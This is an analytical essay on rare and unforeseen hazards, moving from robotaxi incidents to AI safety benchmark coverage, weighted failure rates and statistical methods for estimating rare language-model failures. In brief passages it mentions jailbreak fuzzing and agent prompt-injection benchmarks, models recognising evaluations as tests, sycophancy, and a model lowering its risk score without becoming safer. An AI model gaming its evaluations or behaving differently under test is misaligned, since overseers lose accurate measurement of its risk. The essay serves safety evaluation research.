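Drivers knew nearly all of these hazards long before robotaxis existed. The Cruise crash comes closest to being an unknown unknown, but even there only the combination was new. Few of these failures can therefore be explained by dangers nobody could have foreseen, and more can be explained by situations that were rare in the data. For example, Waymo had driven relatively few freeway miles, so its cars had presumably met fewer closed freeway lanes than dark traffic lights or delivery vans.

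The cars often failed while following a rule meant for safety or good manners, which rarity does not explain. Uber's car delayed braking to avoid needless hard stops. Cruise's car pulled over to get out of traffic, and Waymo's drove past school buses to avoid obstructing them. On the freeway, some cars entered roadworks while avoiding something else. This resembles the brittleness that Lehman and colleagues describe, in which preparing for one danger increases exposure to another, except that here the second danger was usually known too. A team that lists 50 hazards and writes a good response to each still has 1,225 pairs of hazards in which the response to one might cause trouble with the other, and the number of pairs grows faster than the list.

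A defender of Amos-Binks and colleagues could say that these pairs are the unknown unknowns. Whether a hazard counts as known does depend on how finely one describes it. Designers have always listed "roadworks" as a hazard, but not a particular row of cones next to a particular piece of debris. In practice, it matters whether learning to handle one instance protects the car in the next. With closed lanes it did not reliably do so, much as Go programs that learned to defend the rings they had trained on still lost to variations. The similarity may be superficial, because public accounts of the October and November incidents do not establish whether they repeated the faults of May or had new causes.

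Risk management also depends on the people who run the cars. In each of Waymo's cases, the company had a way to detect the problem, usually its own monitoring, and could change every car within weeks, whereas a human driver who learns to respect a traffic break teaches nobody else. This is why Dietterich's closed-world agent can survive in an open world as long as people keep extending its list. The freeway incidents show how this arrangement fails when people wrongly believe they have extended the list.

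### Injury rates and missing denominators

Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars failed in many of the challenging situations that people handle. That is a good argument for failures that often injure people, but the injury rate doesn't include failures that injure nobody, such as the eleven closed-lane incidents of the autumn. Even a new hazard that caused ten injury crashes would have barely changed the result. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, so ten more would have lowered the reduction from 82% to 81%.

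An average is also a poor way to estimate the risk of failures that many cars share. The usual confidence intervals, like the rule of three, treat crashes as independent, but a shared fault can make many cars fail at once. Seven cars drove into the same kind of closure in one day in May, and the power cut stopped cars all over San Francisco. If such a fault were deadly, it could kill several people in one day after hundreds of millions of miles with a good safety record, and the earlier statistics would not have shown the risk.

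The case reports have the opposite weakness, because they count failures without counting successes. Eleven incidents in six weeks would be a failure rate of about one in 900 if Waymo's cars met 10,000 closed lanes in that time, but one in nine if they met only 100. The lower rate might compare well with that of human drivers, who also drive into roadworks and pass stopped school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not give the figures. Publicity adds to the bias, because a video of a robotaxi dodging the police spreads more widely than one of a robotaxi waiting behind them.

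Better reporting could fill some of the gaps in the data. Operators must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, and IIHS could calculate crash rates for Waymo only because the company voluntarily publishes its mileage. Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often robotaxis mishandle closed lanes, school buses or hand signals, because that requires knowing how many they have encountered.

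## A survey of which risks safety benchmarks test

Amos-Binks and colleagues' third claim is that fixed tests miss both rare and unforeseen hazards. Robotaxi companies can check their test results against millions of miles of driving. Language model developers rely more on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks to find out which risks they test and how they score them.

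### Finding and coding the benchmarks

Yu and colleagues searched preprints and the papers of the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They looked for papers whose title or abstract contained the word "benchmark" and at least one term from a list that included "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "adversarial". They then read the abstracts and kept papers in English that introduced a safety-related benchmark.

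Two team members first coded the same ten items to agree on definitions. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, a second person checked each coding, and they settled disagreements by discussion. After 160 benchmarks, the team found no new patterns in further batches of 10 to 15, and continued to 210 to make sure. Among other questions, they asked where each benchmark belongs in the grid of known and unknown risks.

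| Type of risk | Benchmarks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | 170 | 81% | ToxiGen, which measures well-documented kinds of toxic text |
| Known unknown | 33 | 16% | GPTFuzz, which keeps altering prompts to find new ways past a model's safeguards |
| Unknown known | 5 | 2% | CARNOVEL, which tests self-driving systems in conditions unlike their training data |
| Unknown unknown | 2 | 1% | LLMArena, which has language-model agents interact in changing environments |

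Another unknown known, documented elsewhere but neglected in safety benchmarks, is contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data.

Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks (79%) base their scores mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures, so a rude remark and a bomb recipe may each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those justify the grades, for example by citing an industry standard. Only 72 (34%) explicitly state which risks they leave out. Most (143, or 68%) test a single exchange, which cannot reveal harm that builds up over a long conversation.

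### How far to trust the counts

Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends, not precise measurements. The coding required judgement; for example, they class AgentDojo as a test of known unknowns and InjecAgent as a test of known knowns, although both test agents against injection attacks. One of the five entries they class as unknown knowns is a paper on children's rights and big data, which most people would not call a benchmark.

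The coders could also mark an answer as partial or mixed. Judging by their full table, the total of 166 includes benchmarks that only partly use pass-or-fail scoring, while the total of 72 excludes those that only partly describe their omissions. Both choices are defensible, but they make the benchmarks look worse.

The search also affected the results, because its terms did not include "robustness" or "distribution shift". It could find a test of unfamiliar conditions only if the abstract also used a word such as "safety". It did not cover companies' private testing or the monitoring of systems in service. The list also appears to end in 2025, before the experiments that altered the environments of language-model agents. Stopping when no new patterns appear is a sensible way to collect kinds of weakness, but it does not make the percentages representative of all safety testing.

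The count of unknown unknowns is low partly because of how the term is defined. Somebody has to think of a hazard to put it in a fixed benchmark, and it is then no longer an unknown unknown, so under a strict definition the count would be zero. The two exceptions qualify because their methods revealed behaviour that Yu and colleagues consider unanticipated. In one, Perez and co-authors had language models write test questions, which showed, among other things, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Running those questions today tests for a known problem.

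The count of unknown knowns has a similar limit. If 100 safety benchmarks tested distribution shift, the problem would no longer be neglected, and the coders would have to move all 100 benchmarks to another row.

Of the benchmarks, 186 (89%) use fixed data, a more useful figure because it doesn't depend on what anyone knew at the time. Reading the answers to fixed prompts can still reveal unexpected behavior, but a pass-or-fail score doesn't record it. For example, Lia and Dipta found that an agent had paid a coworker twice in a run that the automatic checker passed.

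The survey therefore supports part of the third claim. Most published safety benchmarks test for a fixed list of known risks, and few include a warning about what is missing. But Yu and colleagues did not compare benchmark scores with later failures in service, so the survey does not show how often systems that score well later fail.

### Weighting failures by real use

A pass rate also ignores how often people make the kind of request being tested. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

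weighted failure rate = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real messages that fall into the category. Their example takes its refusal rates from a benchmark of known risks. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 5,694 risky requests in 314 categories drawn from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. A language model scores each reply 0 if it helps, 0.5 if ambiguous and 1 if it refuses, and the refusal rate is the share of replies that score 1.

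The prevalences come from chat logs. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their chats.

The model in the example is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, so the results say little about current models.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Weighted failures per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
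| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The model fails to refuse 19.4% of requests for sexual content. Weighting this rate by 0.0593 gives about 0.0115, or 11,500 per million. The unweighted failure rate for sexual content is nine times the rate for self-harm, but the weighted rate is about 1,000 times as high.

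The main text of the paper's latest version has an error in the last two rows. It gives violence a refusal rate of 80.6% and a result of 1.15 × 10⁻², and sexual content a refusal rate of 84.8% and a result of 1.2 × 10⁻³. With those refusal rates, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10⁻³ for violence and 9.0 × 10⁻³ for sexual content. The appendix swaps the refusal rates and results between the two categories, and its arithmetic is correct, so the table here follows the appendix.

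The weights depend heavily on whose chats they come from. Zhao and colleagues also analysed ShareGPT, an older collection of chats, and found that only 0.08% of it was sexual and 0.06% violent. With the ShareGPT figures, the weighted rate for sexual content falls from 11,500 per million to about 155, and the rate for violence from 1,200 to about 91. Self-harm and hate both round to 0.00% in ShareGPT, so failures in those categories would count for almost nothing, and the test would have the same observational bias as the training.

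WildChat, by contrast, may overstate how common toxicity is. Its users did not need an account, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this anonymity may have attracted more toxic conversations. The measured rate of toxicity also depends on the detector. When Zhao and colleagues ran two programs that flag toxic text, at least one flagged 10.46% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.73%.

The formula also assumes that a model fails on real messages as often as on benchmark prompts in the same category. A message about self-harm may come from someone asking for support, and refusing to answer could be wrong. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal.

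### Adding severity

Even with accurate prevalence estimates, this weighting can hide a rare catastrophe. Suppose a chatbot receives two kinds of harmful request, for insults and for help making a dangerous pathogen.

| | Insults | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Failure rate | 20% | 50% |
| Failures per million requests | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| Harm per failure | 1 | 1 million |
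| Expected harm per million requests | 2,000 | 50,000 |

If we only count failures, insults look 40,000 times as important as the pathogen. A developer who wanted to lower the total would work on insults and could leave the pathogen failures untouched. If we weight failures by severity, the pathogen accounts for 25 times as much expected harm as insults.

The severity scale has to be wide enough to reflect how much worse some harms are than others. On a scale from 1 to 5, the pathogen would score 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, still far below the 2,000 for insults. Many benchmarks that grade severity use short scales like this, and Yu and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether each step represents a similar increase in harm.

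Yu and colleagues recognise that risk depends on more than frequency, and they illustrate a fuller calculation with copyright. They imagine a platform that handles 3.65 million queries a year. About 1% of the queries are attempts to trick the model, the model fails on 0.6% of those, 0.2% of the failures lead to legal action, and each case costs $31,591. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. The inputs are rough. For example, the 1% covers all attempts to trick a model, because nobody has measured the share that concern copyright.

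The calculation also understates the risk from very large awards. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to a typical award. An expected loss should be calculated from the ordinary average, which a few huge awards pull upwards. Yu and colleagues put an award two standard deviations above the middle at $2.9 million. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the ordinary average is roughly $400,000 and the expected loss rises to about $180,000 a year, most of it from awards much larger than the typical one.

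A newer example in the same paper applies severity to 2026 models. Yu and colleagues wrote scenarios in which an American teenager has a mental-health problem and tested chatbots on simulated conversations based on them. They then combined the quality of the replies with the severity of each problem, how common it is and how many teenagers use each service. For suicide attempts that cause injury, they estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate replies at the same rate, 12.5%, so the difference comes from reach. ChatGPT has an estimated 59% share and Claude 3%. Relative to share, the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is lower. A health official deciding where to act first could use the total, but a parent choosing a chatbot would need the figure per user.

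Older industries set limits that combine likelihood with severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Developers of the most advanced AI systems more often set capability thresholds, such as a level of hacking skill that triggers extra safeguards. These thresholds show that harm is possible but not how likely it is.

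### Looking for risks that nobody has listed

Severity weights apply only to hazards already listed in the table. Engineers have methods for finding unlisted hazards before they cause harm. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process, then asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. Applying "more" to Waymo's remote assistance would have led a team to ask what happens when hundreds of cars request help at once.

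*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that such methods suit bounded, predictable systems better than general-purpose AI, whose parts and users interact in complicated ways. The usual alternatives have weaknesses of their own:

- **Lists of risk categories** help teams avoid blind spots, but they can give a false impression of completeness. When Zeng and colleagues compared three earlier benchmarks with their own list, the broadest covered 71% of its 45 middle-level categories. AIR-Bench covers them all, but the list contains only risks that governments and companies had already written down.
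- **Databases of past incidents** depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent events that attracted publicity. They also cannot contain an event that has not happened yet.

The paper lists how to systematically identify events with no historical precedent as an open problem. It classes this as a challenge to traditional risk management itself, not as a failure by developers to apply an agreed method. It deliberately proposes no solution. It also cites Yu and colleagues on the lack of guidance for turning test results into estimates of risk, so the two sources are not independent on that point.

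Yu and colleagues recommend ways to search for risks beyond a fixed list. Programs can keep altering test prompts, agents can interact with one another until something unexpected happens, and outsiders can submit failures for the next version of a benchmark. They also suggest grouping a model's outputs by pattern instead of by preset category, which could reveal an unlisted kind of failure. They do not measure how many new hazards these methods find or miss.

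## Measuring hazards that testing has not yet met

The searches that Yu and colleagues recommend can find new hazards, but a developer also needs to know how much remains to be found. An evaluation of the long tail has to estimate how often the agent fails in rare situations that people already know about, how much hazard nobody has encountered yet, and how the agent behaves when it encounters something unexpected. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others; for example, a car that handles black ice well may still drive into a flood.

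### Importance sampling

Suppose a car meets black ice on one drive in 10,000, and crashes on 20% of those drives and no others. Its true crash rate is 20 per million drives. An engineer who simulates 1,000 randomly sampled drives has a 98% chance of seeing no crashes, and would then estimate the rate as zero.

Importance sampling makes the hazard more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards:

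P(crash) ≈ (1/N) Σ [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] · 1[x_i is a crash]

Here N is the number of simulated drives, p(x) is the probability of drive x in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test. If the engineer puts ice on half of the 1,000 drives, about 100 of them end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 20 per million. The typical error is about 10%, and ordinary simulation would need about 5.5 million drives to match that accuracy. Feng and colleagues use the same correction for the crashes in their trained traffic.

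The method can fail badly if the engineer overlooks a cause. Suppose low sun dazzles the car on one real drive in 1,000 and causes a crash on 10% of those drives, but the test includes low sun on only one drive in 10,000. The true crash rate is now 120 per million. The estimates are still correct on average over many tests, but in 99 tests out of 100 no sun crash occurs and the estimate is about 20 per million. In the remaining test, a single sun crash has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 1%.

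O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues gave an early demonstration on a complete driving system in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They trained a model of ordinary motorway traffic on recordings of Interstate 80 in California, then simulated a self-driving car among five other vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch. A search program repeatedly ran simulations, picked out the most dangerous ones and changed the traffic to make similar ones more likely. The program learned to box the car in and to speed up the vehicles behind it by about 20%.

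The resulting traffic produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. For the rarest events in one experiment, 100,000 drives in this traffic gave an estimate of 20 per million with a standard error of 9. The same number of ordinary drives gave the same estimate with a standard error of 14, because it was based on only two events. These gains are much smaller than the 2,100-fold gain that Feng and colleagues reported five years later. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that the estimated probability is meaningful only if the model of ordinary traffic is accurate.

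### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Importance sampling has to produce failures to count them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts failures from a test that may have produced none. The method uses the variation in a language model's answers to the same query. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only refusals may still have an elicitation probability of 1%. The largest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

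The table gives an invented example. Here p is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds.

| Queries (n) | p | −ln p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% | 8 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 14% | 2 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 37% | 1 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries, n, halves −ln p, so a graph of −ln(−ln p) against ln n is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit such a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all.

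The method was tested on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries generated for each. It used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when a sample of 900 queries was used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

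The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. The main experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

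Many small risks can also add up, even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

The forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and Jones and colleagues never extended them by more than three orders of magnitude. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a forecast can be too low even when that assumption holds. A kind of query that makes up one in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a test of 1,000 queries, but it will appear about 100 times in a million. If the missing queries are much riskier than the rest, the line fitted to the test results describes only the rest, and the forecast underestimates the risk.

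Schwarzer and Niekum found this pattern on real prompts that the WildChat data set marks as toxic. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They propose training the model itself so that its worst cases lie closer to the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and 60 and made the worst cases less risky. They trained only small models, mostly on artificial tasks, and they warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

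### Estimating very low probabilities

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran three very small language models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs each to measure how often each model chose each possible next token (a word or part of a word). They then picked tokens with measured probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and tested how well various methods could estimate those probabilities with only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model.

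Importance sampling did best. The other approach was to record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to it and extrapolate to the activity that would produce the rare token. One version split each of 65,536 recorded states into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, which produced about 4.3 billion artificial states. This version did better than ordinary sampling.

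Extrapolation can estimate the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it, which is an advantage for unknown hazards. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into a string of bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is practically impossible, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

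*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same test and found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because its search found no input that produced them. A developer could mistake this zero for evidence of safety. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method splits the rare event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event becomes six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of leading to the next. This method was generally the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the recombination method did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A safety team therefore has to decide which error is worse before choosing a method.

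*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies whole answers rather than single tokens, using 313 harmful requests and five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with its most likely words. When it answered each one 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Importance sampling made it possible to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needed. Innocent rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another. One request had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, while the riskiest of 25 rewordings had a 19% chance.

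In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. On their most easily checked events, those rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the work of preparing it. They used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters because checking the estimates takes so many runs.

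These methods need access to a model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only prompts and replies. It also works in stages, moving towards prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. The paper reports tests on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results can help compare models but do not estimate how often users will see such answers.

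*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, instead uses real conversations. Researchers remove identifying details from past conversations, have a new model write the next reply, then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how often each would occur. For GPT-5.4, the paper reports that the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for categories whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Models also classified the simulated conversations as tests about as often as they did real ones, which was not true of traditional evaluations. But past conversations contain only what people asked an older model, and Eshra and colleagues note that the method loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough.

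This effort is necessary because ordinary benchmark scores don't reflect rare failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that models with nearly the same benchmark accuracy can have very different estimated failure rates. A 99.9% reliable system fails 1,000 times in a million attempts, while a 99.999% reliable one fails ten times. A 500-question test can rarely distinguish them.

### The Good–Turing estimate

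A fleet's incident log contains only hazards that the fleet has met, but it still holds information about hazards the fleet has not met. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out how to use this kind of information in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

Suppose a log contains n events, sorted into kinds. Take one event out and check whether the rest of the log still contains its kind. If the kind appeared exactly once, it does not, so the event would have been new to anyone who had seen only the others. Repeating this for every event gives the estimate

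P(next event is a new kind) ≈ f_1 / n

where f_1 is the number of kinds that appear exactly once.

Let p_i be the probability that an event belongs to kind i. The probability that kind i is missing from a log of n events and that the next event is of kind i is p_i(1 − p_i)ⁿ. Summing over all kinds gives the expected chance that the next event is of a new kind, Σ p_i(1 − p_i)ⁿ. Kind i appears exactly once in the log with probability np_i(1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of the estimate f_1/n is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹. The two sums differ only in the exponent, and the estimate is too high by at most 1/n on average.

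Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, each arising once per billion miles, and a fleet drives 270 million miles, about as far as Waymo had driven by June 2026. The fleet should meet each kind 0.27 times on average, or about 270 events in total. The chance of missing a particular kind is e^(−0.27) = 0.763.

| Times met | Expected number of kinds |
|---|---|
| None | 763 |
| Once | 206 |
| More than once | 31 |

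The fleet has met 237 kinds, and the Good–Turing estimate is 206/270 = 0.76. The true value is also 0.76, because 763 of the 1,000 equally common kinds are missing from the log. The engineers could calculate the estimate without knowing that there were 1,000 kinds or how often each arose.

Driving another 270 million miles would reveal about 181 more kinds of event, and the chance that the next event is a new kind would still be 58%. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 4.6 billion miles, or more than 20 years at the pace Waymo had reached in spring 2026.

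With 270 events, the estimate is fairly precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case squared error is about 0.6/n, so the typical error here is at most 0.05. The number of kinds not yet met is much harder to estimate. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a lower bound of f_1²/(2f_2), where f_2 is the number of kinds met exactly twice. In the example f_2 is about 28, so the bound is about 760, close to the true number. But if the world also contained 100,000 kinds of hazard that each arose once per trillion miles, the bound would rise only to about 970. The chance that the next event is of a new kind would rise only from 0.76 to 0.78, and Good–Turing would still estimate it correctly.

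Meeting a hazard once may not be enough to prepare for it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations with too few examples in the data, as well as those with none. In the example, the next event has a 97% chance of being of a kind the fleet has met at most once.

### What breaks the estimate

Good–Turing assumes that events are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. An open world violates this assumption, and so do repeated software updates. Starting a new log for each release helps, but each log then contains few events.

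Failures that share a cause also distort the estimate. Suppose a power cut adds 300 reports of stalled cars to the log of 270 events. The estimate falls from 206/270 = 0.76 to 206/570 = 0.36, although the new reports contain no information about any other hazard. Counting the power cut as a single event would prevent this drop.

The estimate depends most of all on what counts as a kind. If the engineers sort the same 270 events into ten broad groups, such as "roadworks" and "weather", every group will probably appear many times, so f_1 will be zero and no kinds will seem to be missing. If they treat every event as unique, f_1 is 270 and the estimate is 1. Neither estimate is useful. One reasonable rule is to count two events as the same kind if the same fix would have prevented both, and to agree on this before anyone opens the log. Engineers may still disagree about particular cases, so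 they should also report the estimate under a broader and a narrower grouping.

The estimate also counts only events that reach the log, so a counterfactual near miss that the car records as normal driving adds nothing to f_1 or n. And it treats a scratched bumper and a death alike, so the worst kinds of event may not have appeared yet even if the chance of a new kind is falling.

### Testing how an agent handles surprise

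Neither estimate shows how the agent will respond to a new hazard. Evaluators can test this with situations they keep secret from the agent's builders, as the SAIL-ON programme did with its firewall. They need new situations for each version, because the builders will have seen the old ones.

The number of different surprises matters more than the number of runs. Twenty hidden changes tested 50 times each make 1,000 runs but only 20 samples of how the agent handles something new. If the agent copes with all 20, it could still fail on up to 14% of similar changes, at 95% confidence, by the exact version of the rule of three. That limit applies only to changes the same evaluators might have invented.

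Matched tasks, like those in BackDrop, have clean and altered versions that are equally hard apart from the change, so comparing them shows how much damage the change does. Evaluators should run the clean version twice to estimate how many failures are due to chance. Suppose an agent passes 180 clean tasks and then fails the altered versions of 54 of them. If it also fails 9 of the 180 on a second clean run, chance accounts for about 9 of the 54 failures and the change for about 45.

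Stopping may be the right response to a surprise, so completing the task is not the only acceptable outcome. In the next table, which uses an invented scale, a completed task earns 1 point, a safe stop earns 0 and a harmful outcome loses 20. Each agent attempts 100 altered tasks.

| Agent | Completed | Stopped safely | Caused harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 95 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Careful | 80 | 19 | 1 | 60 |
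| Always stops | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The bold agent ranks first by success rate, the agent that always stops ranks first by harm rate, and the careful agent ranks first by combined score. The combined ranking depends on the penalty for harm. With a penalty of 100 points, the agent that always stops would rank first, so evaluators have to base the penalty on the actual severity of the harm and publish the raw counts as well.

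A stop scores 0 only if it is safe, and a software agent that abandons a transfer halfway has not stopped safely. Evaluators should therefore check the state the agent leaves behind. They should also count needless stops on clean tasks, because users tend to switch off a system that keeps interrupting them.

### ISO 21448

Carmakers have a formal framework for this work in the international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that a vehicle may cause even though nothing in it has broken, such as when low sun dazzles a working camera. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults.

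ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four regions by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers first shrink the known hazardous region by improving the design or restricting where and when the car may drive, and they test the result. They then look for unknown hazardous scenarios by analysing the limits of the sensors and software, running randomised simulations and driving long distances on real roads. Each scenario they find moves into the known hazardous region, where they can deal with it. They continue the search after release by monitoring cars in service.

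Under the standard, a developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, not that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain. The Good–Turing estimate could support that argument by estimating how often new kinds of hazard still turn up. Developers also have to fix the hazards they find, as Waymo's repeated incidents in closed freeway lanes showed. A software update can make a safe scenario hazardous, as happened with Waymo's cars around stopped school buses.

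### A plan for one agent

The same methods can be combined for other agents, such as a language-model agent that will pay a company's suppliers, handling a million invoices a year. The worst outcome would be a large payment to the wrong account. All the figures in this example are invented.

1. **Known rare failures.** About one invoice in 20,000 is a fraudulent request to send money to a new account. The evaluators write 1,000 such requests, and the agent pays 20 of them. Weighting this 2% by the real frequency gives 1 wrong payment per million invoices, or about one a year. At $200,000 each, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. This test could not detect a hazard missing from the list, and its result would be too low if criminals learned which requests work.

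2. **A forecast of the worst invoice.** The evaluators pick 1,000 past invoices at random and run the agent on each one 100 times in a copy of the payment system, with more runs for any invoice that it ever gets wrong. They extend the line through the ten highest failure rates to a million invoices, which is as far as Jones and colleagues tested their method. This could not detect a dangerous type of invoice that is too rare to appear among the 1,000.

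3. **Unseen hazards.** For three months, the agent proposes payments and a clerk approves or rejects each one. Out of 250,000 invoices, the clerks record 120 errors of 45 kinds, and 30 of those kinds appear once. The chance that the next error is a new kind is 30/120, or 25%. At the same error rate, a year of a million invoices would bring 480 errors, about 120 of them of kinds that the trial never revealed. The estimate could not detect errors that the clerks overlooked, and it says nothing about how costly the new kinds would be.

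4. **Surprise.** A separate team invents 40 changes, such as a bank that starts reporting amounts in cents, and keeps them from the developers. It tests each change on ten matched pairs of tasks and scores safe stops as well as completed payments. Some changes affect every copy of the agent at once, to find out whether the clerks can cope with hundreds of questions in an hour. The agent causes harm under 6 of the 40 changes, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 30%. This could not detect a weakness that only a stranger change would expose, or show how often such changes happen in practice.

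5. **Limited release.** The company caps each payment and the daily total, so that one unforeseen error cannot ruin it, and raises the caps only while the record stays good. Whenever the model or the payment software changes, the evaluators repeat the first four parts and start a new error log. Monitoring could not detect a loss that nobody recognises as one, such as a false supplier whose small monthly invoices look exactly like all the others.
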